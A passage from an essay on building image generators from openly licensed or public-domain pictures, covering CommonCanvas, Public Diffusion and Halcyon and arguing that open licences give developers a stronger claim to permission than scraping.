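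CommonCanvas still relied indirectly on scraping, though, because the captioning model had learned partly from scraped pictures. It also has weaknesses that a general comparison can miss. Jordan Meyer, who worked on a rival model, says in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion* that CommonCanvas's photographs can look washed out and its paintings tend to lack detail. And open licences don't keep protected characters out of a model. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse that a version of CommonCanvas produced.

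Meyer's company, Spawning, went further and used only public-domain pictures. Open Future's *PD12M* praises Spawning's dataset for showing clearly where the pictures came from. An artist who adapts the resulting model, Public Diffusion, to their own work would therefore know that no other copyrighted work was used to train it. But recent art is much scarcer in the public domain, and an interviewer asked Spawning whether such a model could draw neon lights or pop art.

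By 2026, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had collected about 110 million pictures from Flickr and Wikimedia whose terms allow commercial use. After removing duplicates and unsuitable pictures, they released 100 million for training, with a record of each picture's licence and the credit due to its maker. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) describes Halcyon, a generator since trained on these pictures. Halcyon, Adobe's Firefly and the photograph-only model that Ren and colleagues built show that there are several ways to make a generator without scraping the web indiscriminately.

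Goetze's argument about expectations also applies to open licences, since someone who chose one on Flickr in 2010 didn't foresee image generators any more than an illustrator with an ordinary portfolio did. Creative Commons maintains in *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026) that "Open licensing has always been conditional". Some licences, for example, require anyone who reuses a picture to credit its maker, and generated images come without that credit. But a person who tells strangers they may reuse a picture, even commercially, has accepted uses nobody could list in advance, unlike someone who only posts a picture. Developers who train on openly licensed pictures therefore have a much better claim to permission, as long as they keep to the conditions and respect later objections where they can.

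Openly licensed pictures may still not be enough to train the best generators. Stable Diffusion 2 came out in 2022, and current commercial models are far better. Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that the best openly available models train on hundreds of millions to billions of pictures and videos, so a set of 100 million is small by comparison. A developer who wants to match those models may need pictures that only their owners can supply. But if those pictures make a generator noticeably better, their value to the developer is a reason to offer the owners money, not a reason to skip asking.
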